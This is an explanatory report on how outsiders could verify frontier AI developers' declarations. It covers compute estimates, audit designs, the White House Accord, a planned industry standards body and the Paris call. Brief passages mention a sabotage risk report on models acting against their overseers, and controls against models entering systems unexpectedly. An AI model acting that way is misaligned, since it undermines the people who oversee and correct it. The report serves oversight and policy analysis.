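# A single independent body to verify AI developers' safety and compute declarations

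## What developers declare and what it means to settle a declaration

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A declaration is a formal statement that one of these companies makes about its own work, such as how much computing power went into a model, how the model performed in safety tests or which safeguards surround it. Governments, customers, insurers and competitors rely on these declarations. The company that makes a declaration holds most of the evidence for or against it, so researchers, legislators and, more recently, the companies themselves have proposed ways for outsiders to check. The proposals differ on whether one independent body or several auditors should do the checking, and on whether the checker should also decide what happens to a developer whose declaration turns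 out to be false.

### A compute figure and a safety claim

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Regulators use it as a rough proxy for a model's likely capability, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examine this use for the European Commission in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In the EU, developers record the number on the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). They give it to at least two significant figures (the form's example is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and describe how they measured or estimated it. The entry is not public. The AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, receives it only on request and must keep it confidential. National authorities get only the order of magnitude, and businesses that build on the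 model get no compute figure. The form also has entries for chip-days of training and energy in megawatt-hours, which a verifier can compare with the compute figure.

Reviewing a safety claim requires judgement rather than recomputing a total. Anthropic, for example, has published a sabotage risk report, its own assessment of the danger that a model might act against the people and systems around it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out an external review of that assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts the review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, but places it at the lowest of four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can give. A reviewer of such a report has to judge whether the tests would have revealed the dangerous behaviour if it existed, whether results from a test setting carry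 over to ordinary use, and whether the remaining risk is small enough. Two competent people can look at the same evidence and disagree on that last question.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly, and current methods for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything about them to another party. The same brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) bases a policy on this contrast, because cloud providers already meter, log and bill compute by the hour, while rules about what a model can do require subjective judgement.

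Almost any declaration has a part that records and measurement can settle and a part that requires judgment, though the proportions differ a great deal between compute and safety. A compute figure may be an estimate, and the developer has to choose a method and decide which experiments to include in the total. A safety declaration contains plain matters of fact, such as whether the company ran the tests it describes and whether it ran them on the version it then released. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check such facts by repeating a sample of the company's tests and by comparing the audited model statistically with the one on sale.

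### Why public information is not enough

AI developers disclose little, and the amount has recently fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers on what they make public, reports an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training compute was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% in 2024.

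Publishing more would help only up to a point. Companies do tend to publish the results of safety tests, but Brundage and colleagues point out that public accounts rarely give the exact test conditions, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. A full description of how a safeguard works can help someone break it, and details of how a model might help build a biological weapon are better left unpublished. A developer may also use its most capable model only inside the company, and testing the public product reveals nothing about that model.

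Outside evaluators who see non-public material mostly do so under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and the developer can influence when the work happens, what it covers and whether anyone reads the result. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to please the developer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says bluntly that self-reporting cannot replace external checks. Defining an external check is harder, and the word "audit" refers to several different jobs.

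### One declaration, five functions

In a hypothetical case, a country requires government authorisation for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A developer trains a new model without seeking authorisation and declares that the run used 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold.

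Before anybody can check this number, somebody must set a standard that includes both the threshold and the rules for counting. The same activity may fall above or below the threshold depending on whether the total includes abandoned runs, or the later training that turns a raw model into a product. This is one reason Erben and colleagues raise the need for standardised methods. The standard for a safety declaration is harder to write because it has to specify which tests are sufficient and how much risk is tolerable.

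The next step is verification, which means establishing from evidence whether the declaration is true. An auditor goes through the company's logs and hardware records and arrives at 1.1 × 10²⁶. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to cover any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. One side (the "Prover") tries to show that it complies, and the other (the "Verifier") draws its own conclusions. That usage suits treaties between states, which often have no judge above them. In a domestic regime, different people could establish the facts and judge compliance, and the broader definition doesn't separate those two jobs.

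The auditor's figure does not settle a declaration, because it and the developer's figure are both estimates. The gap between them could reflect an honest difference of method, a careless mistake or a lie. Determination is the formal ruling on whether the declaration was true or the duty was met, and whoever makes it must also decide who gets the benefit of the doubt when records are missing. Following a practice in financial auditing, Brundage and colleagues argue that the auditor should draw the unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason.

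Settlement makes the ruling binding. In the example, the government might fine the developer or bar it from using the model until it has been authorised. A ruling without settlement is only an opinion, however well founded, as many published evaluations of AI models are today.

Finally, the developer may appeal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies' own use of AI, argues that courts can confirm that documents exist and that officials followed the prescribed procedure, but cannot tell whether the documents are accurate. The same limit would apply here. A judge hearing the compute case could establish that the auditor gave the company a chance to respond, but could not easily redo the calculation, and would find a contested safety judgement even harder to review. This makes the earlier stages more important, and there Brundage and colleagues would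 let companies correct factual errors in a draft and would send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

### What settlement looks like

Settlement takes different forms, depending on who relies on the declaration.

- A certificate: the assessor's approval lets a company display a mark that buyers trust, as with the British Standards Institution's scheme for AI risk management, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.
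- A tradable permit: under the scheme that Christoph proposes, a developer must hold permits to match its compute, and needs fewer of them if independent evaluators find its safeguards strong.
- An insurance payout: money changes hands once someone rules that a defined event has happened, which would also be the trigger for the AI catastrophe bonds proposed in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*.
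- A mutual promise to slow down: a ruling that one party has broken its word releases the others from theirs.

The last of these depends most on checking. Harack and colleagues compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but neither dares to go first. They argue that without verification, states may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want.

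The consequences of a mistake also differ between the two cases. An assessor can withdraw a certificate granted in error, with some embarrassment. But if a false accusation ends an agreement to slow down, the other developers will have resumed training at full speed, and a correction some months later will not restore the agreement. How confident a verifier needs to be therefore depends on the consequences of its finding, and a check that is good enough for a procurement office may be far too weak to support a treaty.

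### Four ways to divide the work

One body could in principle hold all five functions. Most proposals split them, and the main designs differ in where they make the cut.

| Design | Sets the standard | Verifies | Determines | Settles | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single auditor | Legislature, or the auditor itself | The auditor's own staff | The auditor | The auditor, or a regulator bound by its ruling | A court or tribunal |
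| Central body that commissions specialists | Legislature, or the central body | Outside specialists under contract to the body | The central body | The central body, or a regulator bound by its ruling | A court or tribunal |
| Auditor of auditors | The auditor of auditors, with government approval | Private auditors | The private auditor in each case | Whoever relies on the audit, such as a regulator or insurer | Arbitrators, or the auditor of auditors |
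| Competing auditors, no common body | Each auditor, or the contract | Each auditor | Each auditor | Whoever chooses to rely on the audit | Ordinary courts, under the contract |

A single auditor that does all the testing is the easiest design to picture. It employs the engineers, examines every developer and compares them by the same standards. It also needs in-house experts in every relevant field, from chip accounting to biological weapons.

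A central body that commissions specialists uses their expertise but remains responsible for the verification. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for individual audits, in which a lead auditor hires specialist subcontractors but answers for the scope, conclusions and report. Their lead auditor is a private organisation working on one engagement, and they do not propose a single lead auditor for the whole industry. The commissioning body and the single auditor are both forms of central verifier, meaning one body responsible for verifying every covered developer's declarations.

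Brundage and colleagues favour an auditor of auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. An AI counterpart would set standards for private auditors and could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation, but it would not examine developers itself. This separation may be less clear in practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI whose tasks would include accrediting auditors. The planners have not settled whether it should also test models, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays a report in The Information.

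With competing auditors and no common body, each developer finds its own auditor and each auditor uses its own method. This is close to the current arrangement, though most of today's evaluators do less than a full audit. In a well-known family of proposals, the state licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that compete to certify developers against public standards. If the licensing authority inspects the IVOs' work and punishes poor work, it is an auditor of auditors. If it only issues licences, the market still effectively has no common body. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers pick the organisation that will judge them, which both the licensed and unlicensed versions do.

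### Two tests for any design

The design should be judged on whether it makes settlement faster, more consistent and harder to dispute. Speed matters more here than in most fields because developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Consistency means that two developers with the same evidence against them get the same ruling, which is hard to arrange when every audit runs under its own private contract. A ruling can be hard to dispute because the evidence behind it is strong or because the losing side has nowhere to take a complaint, but only strong evidence counts in the design's favour.

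When a ruling is wrong, can anyone hold a named person or organisation responsible? A checker may pass a false declaration or condemn a true one, and each error harms different people. For anyone to be held responsible, outsiders must be able to trace the mistake to whoever made it, and somebody must have the power to impose a penalty or order a remedy. Small rules can help. Brundage and colleagues note that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing.

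The two tests can conflict. A single body that sets the standard, does the testing and makes the final decision may settle a case within a week, but an outsider who suspects a mistake would have to complain to the body that made it. If a dozen auditors share the same work, many people can catch an error, but each auditor can also blame another for it.

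## Existing and proposed verification bodies

As of the end of 2026, several organisations check parts of what frontier developers declare, but none checks every developer. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test models, and private evaluators such as METR review individual companies by agreement. Six American companies have told the White House that each will hire an external auditor, and three of them are also planning a standards body for the industry. Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but the European Commission can demand information from the providers of general-purpose models and fine them.

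### Who tests models now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US government. It is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, which is not a regulator. CAISI can examine a model, publish its findings and write guidance, but it cannot fine a developer or forbid a release. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has similarly limited powers. The British government set it up in 2023 as a research body, and it depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models. If either body finds that a developer's safeguards are weak, the developer decides how to respond.

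A US executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Those partners then get early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Evaluators can do a good deal of testing in 30 days, but they cannot check a compute figure if they have only the finished model and not the training logs.

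ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access. An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model through its development instead of seeing it for a few weeks before release. How much this adds to verification depends on which records the company opens, and the access gives evaluators no power to rule on what they find.

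### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, usually called the White House Accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a decision to keep to self-regulation. The accord has four layers of control. Each company adopts internal controls on its models, an internal team monitors them, an external auditor also monitors them, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews compliance.

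The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December it met the companies and agreed dates with them. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the milestones:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
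- By 31 January 2027, they have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

Under the milestones, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably use to judge its controls. The milestones name no auditor and do not commit the six companies to a shared auditor or a common method. If each company hires its own, the result will be close to a system of competing auditors with no common body, and each auditor will have a conflict of interest.

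The planned audits concern the behaviour of models. According to Reuters, the auditor monitors model safety, and the internal controls are meant to keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The milestones do not include training compute, so an auditor could meet every requirement in the December timetable without examining the records behind a compute declaration.

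Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes a report by Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding. The board committee's review comes closest to a determination. An independent committee can have real influence over executives, and an unfavourable audit report might give it reason to use it. But its members sit on the company's own board, and none of the December milestones commits them to publishing an unfavourable conclusion.

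### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He wanted the US government to back it, and suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need top technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

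Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit self-regulator for American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its decisions have force partly because nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. They also have force because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions. A firm can then go to a federal court.

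The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

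OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed with their Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA, a provisional name) without government oversight. Most public information about SAFA comes from the report's unnamed sources, and Stan notes that her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report.

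Besides accrediting auditors, SAFA would reportedly support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and work out how companies should put their earlier voluntary promises into practice. The last task could help a verifier, because many safety promises are too vague for anyone to say whether a company has kept them, and a shared interpretation would give auditors something to check.

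If the planners decide that SAFA should test models itself, it will resemble the organisation that Hassabis proposed and could become a central verifier for the companies that join. Otherwise it will audit other auditors. Part of the disagreement concerns CAISI. 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models, and that some want to add further tests to the ones it already runs. How the two bodies would divide the work is unsettled, so a developer could face two sets of tests with different results and no rule about which one counts.

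The list of possible leaders also raises possible conflicts of interest. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the field well, but METR is the kind of organisation that SAFA might accredit, and OpenAI is one of the companies it would cover. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list, so the post may go to someone else.

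Meta opposes the whole approach. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. Meta did sign the White House Accord, which fits this view better because each signatory can set up its own controls and hire its own auditor. SAFA's planners do not expect its first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models reach a certain capability level.

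SAFA would set that level itself, and some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to entry. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His complaint has some force against a body that three competitors design by themselves, since their choice of tests could burden rivals more than themselves. FINRA can answer such complaints by pointing out that a public agency has to approve its rules, but under current plans SAFA's rules would not need that approval.

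SAFA's founders have not said what it could do to a company that fails or refuses an assessment. They could write penalties into a membership contract, but a company could escape them by leaving, unless customers, insurers or the government treated membership as a condition of doing business. The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, it does not appear to have opened.

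### The Paris call

France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), an international declaration, on 9 November 2026. In it, governments and companies promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries as signatories, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

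The call's signatories commit to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. The call does not create a verifier, so the strength of the commitment depends on the powers of each country's authority. In Britain, for instance, the institute that tests frontier models cannot enforce standards.

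The developers' own promise on testing is weaker still. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way consistent with existing arrangements. A company that now admits evaluators for a short, narrow test could reasonably claim that it already keeps this promise. The promise to have mechanisms for shutting down a model is firmer, and also covers training and internal use, which outsiders see least.

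The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, verification could become more consistent, and readers could compare results across developers. The repository's contents would still depend on what each signatory classed as sensitive.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks effective enforcement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. It counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, which differs from the Dutch list. The call remains open to new signatures.

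### Audits in legislation

Legislators have addressed AI audits separately in California's SB 813 and AB 1405, Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for California's attorney general to designate private organisations that would certify AI developers. A certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court if its model later caused harm. AB 1405 began the same year as a plan to require AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also take reports of their misconduct.

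These original designs address different weaknesses of the voluntary schemes. A certificate that matters in court gives a developer a reason to seek an audit and to care about the result. A register of auditors gives members of the public somewhere to report an audit they suspect was careless or dishonest. Neither design would replace the other. For example, a state could register every auditor and still leave developers free to ignore them.

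OpenAI is working on a private body. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also called on the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulatory body, ETV Bharat reports. If that happened, SAFA could work for the regulator as a contractor or compete with it.

### Functions without a holder

Apart from the legislation and the European Commission's powers, the main bodies and schemes divide the five functions as follows.

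| Body or scheme | Sets the standard | Verifies | Determines | Settles | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Writes voluntary guidance | Tests some models | No | No | No |
| UK AISI | Develops test methods | Tests some models | No | No | No |
| Private evaluators, such as METR | Their own methods, within a contract | Yes, where the developer agrees | Can give an opinion | No | No |
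| White House Accord | Companies commit to minimum internal standards | An external auditor that the company hires | The company's board committee reviews compliance | No binding penalty | No route announced |
| SAFA (planned) | Yes | Undecided | Not set out | Not set out | Not set out |
| Paris call | Signatories promise a common framework | Independent evaluators, where appropriate | Left to national authorities | Left to national authorities | Left to national authorities |

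Verification has more candidate bodies than any other function, but each leaves out some major developers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all three of the Accord, the SAFA plan and the Paris call. Google is missing from the Paris call, while Meta, Nvidia and xAI have joined only the Accord. Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the Paris call, but they have not signed the Accord and are not among SAFA's founders. No Chinese developer belongs to any of the three. An agreement between all the leading developers to slow down would need a verifier that each of them accepted, and none of these schemes provides one.

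The gaps are larger in what happens after verification. Suppose the developer that declared 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP had signed the White House Accord, and its external auditor found records pointing to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The December milestones contain no common rule for counting compute, so the company could reply that the auditor had included experiments that don't belong in the total. The company's own board committee would consider the dispute. If it sided with the company, the auditor could protest or resign, but could not take the dispute to a body with the power to decide it.

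SAFA might supply the counting rule, if its founders decide to cover compute. Determination and settlement are harder functions to fill, because a private body can bind only companies that have agreed to accept its rulings, and a government body needs a legal basis for both functions. CAISI and UK AISI have closer contact with unreleased models than any other public bodies in their countries, but neither can issue a binding decision based on a test result.

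None of the voluntary schemes has announced a way to appeal. A developer that thinks an auditor has misjudged its model can argue with the auditor or hire another. A competitor or member of the public who thinks the auditor was too lenient has less basis for a challenge, since they may never see the report.

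## Checking a compute declaration

The developer in the earlier example declared 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold, while its auditor calculated 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it. A single disputed input can cause a gap that large. To check a compute declaration, an auditor recalculates the total, compares the inputs with records that the developer does not control, and looks for computing that the developer left out. The recalculation is simple, but establishing the inputs is harder, and some depend on rules about what to count.

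### What the developer submits

The EU already requires such a declaration. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The model's provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

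The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission applies this duty. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Because companies reserve chips well before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life. The notice can be short, with much the same rounded total and description of the method as the EU's documentation form.

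A company can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own authority and impose a fine.

An auditor could not recalculate a total from the notice alone. They would need the model's size, the amount of training data, the number and type of chips, the dates, and a list of the runs that the company included and left out. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a company that gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers about such details risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, on the 24th according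 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Mondaq reports that they covered safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring after release and training data, so they give no public example of a recalculated compute total.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One method counts operations. A language model learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each training token requires about six operations per parameter. Two of these (a multiplication and an addition) process the token, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameter. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the total is roughly

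C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula needs adjusting for a sparse model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. An auditor who used the full parameter count would overstate the total.

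The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, U is utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average) and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose that a developer uses 50,000 chips for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds, and that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The Commission gives almost the same speed for Nvidia's H100 chip. Running at their peak throughout, the chips would perform 3.89 × 10²⁶ operations. The actual total depends on utilisation:

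| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| 23.4% | 0.91 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 25% | 0.97 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 25.7% | 1.00 × 10²⁶ | At the threshold |
| 28.3% | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 40% | 1.56 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

If the developer in the earlier example had used these chips, its figure would correspond to 23.4% utilisation and the auditor's to 28.3%. They could agree on the number of chips and the length of training and still disagree about whether the developer needed authorisation. An auditor also cannot safely assume a standard utilisation rate. The Commission assumed 50% when it estimated the compute of two reference models, and the same assumption here would give 1.94 × 10²⁶ FLOP, double the total at 25%.

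The two formulas are most useful together. Suppose the developer says it trained a dense model with one trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 0.96 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about 25% utilisation. If the data records show 26 trillion tokens, the total is 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the implied utilisation is 40%. A developer that wanted to understate its total would therefore have to falsify its data and hardware records by matching amounts.

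Even accurate utilisation records can overstate the compute that counts towards the threshold. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The Commission leaves this recomputation out of the total because it does not make the model more capable, but the chips still perform it. If a developer recomputes everything, each token takes about eight operations per parameter instead of six. Chips that measure their own activity might then show 33% utilisation, or 1.30 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the example, when the total under the Commission's rules is only 0.97 × 10²⁶. An auditor who missed this would wrongly conclude that the company had crossed the threshold.

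### Error margins near a threshold

Under the guidelines, a company may use any method if its estimate is, in its own best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The Commission allows such a wide margin because precise estimates can be hard to make, for instance before training ends. The company must document its assumptions and the uncertainty in them.

If the same margin applied to the earlier example, a declaration of 0.91 × 10²⁶ FLOP would allow for a true value between 0.64 × 10²⁶ and 1.18 × 10²⁶. The auditor's figure falls inside that range, so the declaration would be acceptable as an estimate even though the run had probably crossed the threshold. Whoever makes the determination would need to rule separately on whether the company declared honestly and whether it needed authorisation. The margin helps only with the first question, because for any declared total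 between about 0.77 × 10²⁶ and 1.43 × 10²⁶, the true value could lie on either side of the threshold.

Lawmakers can set a rule in advance for cases where the estimated range of compute includes the threshold. Otherwise, the outcome may depend on the auditor's choice of method. They could use the best estimate, which is simple but could lead to disputes over small changes in utilisation. They could instead apply the duty to any company whose range reaches the threshold, unless the company produces a more accurate measurement. That would catch some runs that were below the threshold, but it would give companies a reason to keep good records.

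A wide margin also tempts companies to choose a convenient figure. A developer whose internal estimate was 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could declare 0.95 × 10²⁶ and point out that the two are within 30% of each other. The words "best judgement" rule this out, but an auditor would have to find the internal estimate to prove a breach. A large error is harder to excuse after training has finished. The *Issue Brief* on measuring compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several frontier developers, accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. That limit covers shortcuts in the calculation, such as ignoring minor parts of the model, and does not specify how accurately a company must know its utilisation.

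The EU's lower threshold avoids these problems for the largest models. The example run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about six days at 40% utilisation, or nine days at 25%, and would finish at roughly ten to sixteen times the threshold. But a threshold this low also covers many other companies. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass it within months and called it outdated. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, but Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold towards 10²⁶ would mean that the disputed cases included some of the most powerful models.

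### What belongs in the total

The Commission's general rule is that companies should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This rule is harder to apply now that training involves more than just one long run on a fixed collection of text.

A developer may split a run across several data centres. If it owns the whole project, it adds up the compute from all the parts. The Commission treats everything the company does to the model after the main run as work on the same model. A developer that combines the parameters of existing models also counts the compute that went into each one. Records are harder to assemble when one company trains a model and another continues the work, because each has only its own share. The guidelines have separate rules for a company that modifies someone else's model. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to train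 large models across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a verifier who watched only the largest data centres could miss much of a run.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data also make a compute declaration harder to check, because both can use a lot of computing to produce text that the developer then throws away. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. In the Commission's example, a company that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100 if the data is not public.

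The usual formula, 6 × P × D, can miss most of this work. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a developer uses a model to generate 100 samples of equal length, then trains the same model on ten of them. Generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. An auditor who applied the formula to the ten selected samples would count 60 of the 260 units, less than a quarter.

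In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more powerful parent model. The Commission requires the developer to count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless the resulting data is public, but not the compute used to train the parent. A distilled model can therefore have a small, accurate total even though much of its ability comes from a far larger training run. An auditor can confirm the total, but regulators would still be wrong to treat it as a good measure of what the model can do.

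Some exclusions depend on why the developer did the work. The Commission does not count compute used for safety testing, for training separate reward models (which score a model's attempts), or for research whose only benefit is what the company's staff learn. It also excludes failed experiments with synthetic data if the company discards the results, but it counts discarded samples if they were part of producing a dataset that the company used. The chips perform the same kind of operation in both cases, so an auditor would need project records or interviews to tell them apart.

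The industry's rules for counting compute do not fully match the EU's. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions of a model and has no rule for synthetic data. Two developers could therefore honestly report different totals for identical work. The counting rule can also determine what a developer owes, as it would under the compute permits Christoph proposes. A common counting standard would prevent these disagreements better than a more thorough audit, because an auditor cannot correct an ambiguity in the rule.

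### Records for checking the figure

A developer's logs are the most detailed record of a run, but the developer can alter them, so an auditor needs evidence from other sources. Each source covers a different part of the calculation.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it helps to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers and resellers | How many chips a company could have used | Does not show where the chips are now or what they do |
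| Cloud bills | Cloud providers | How many chip-hours a company rented, and when | No bill exists if the developer owns the data centre |
| Power use | Utilities and data-centre operators | Whether a site was busy during a given period | Training can look like other heavy computing |
| Training logs | The developer | Training data, utilisation and interruptions | The developer can alter or omit entries |
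| Sampled recomputation | The auditor | Whether recorded training steps took place as described | Cannot find steps missing from the record |
| Monitoring hardware | The verifier, with devices at the data centre | What the chips actually worked on | Needs physical protection and further development |
| Staff accounts | Current and former employees | Hidden runs and altered logs | Someone has to know about the violation and speak up |

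Chip sales and cloud bills help establish the number of chips and the length of the run, but they give little information about utilisation, the disputed input in the example. Power use can narrow the range of possible utilisation, because busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones. To use it, an auditor would have to predict the best utilisation that a particular training job could achieve on a particular set of chips, and then how much power the job would draw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, lists this modelling as an open problem.

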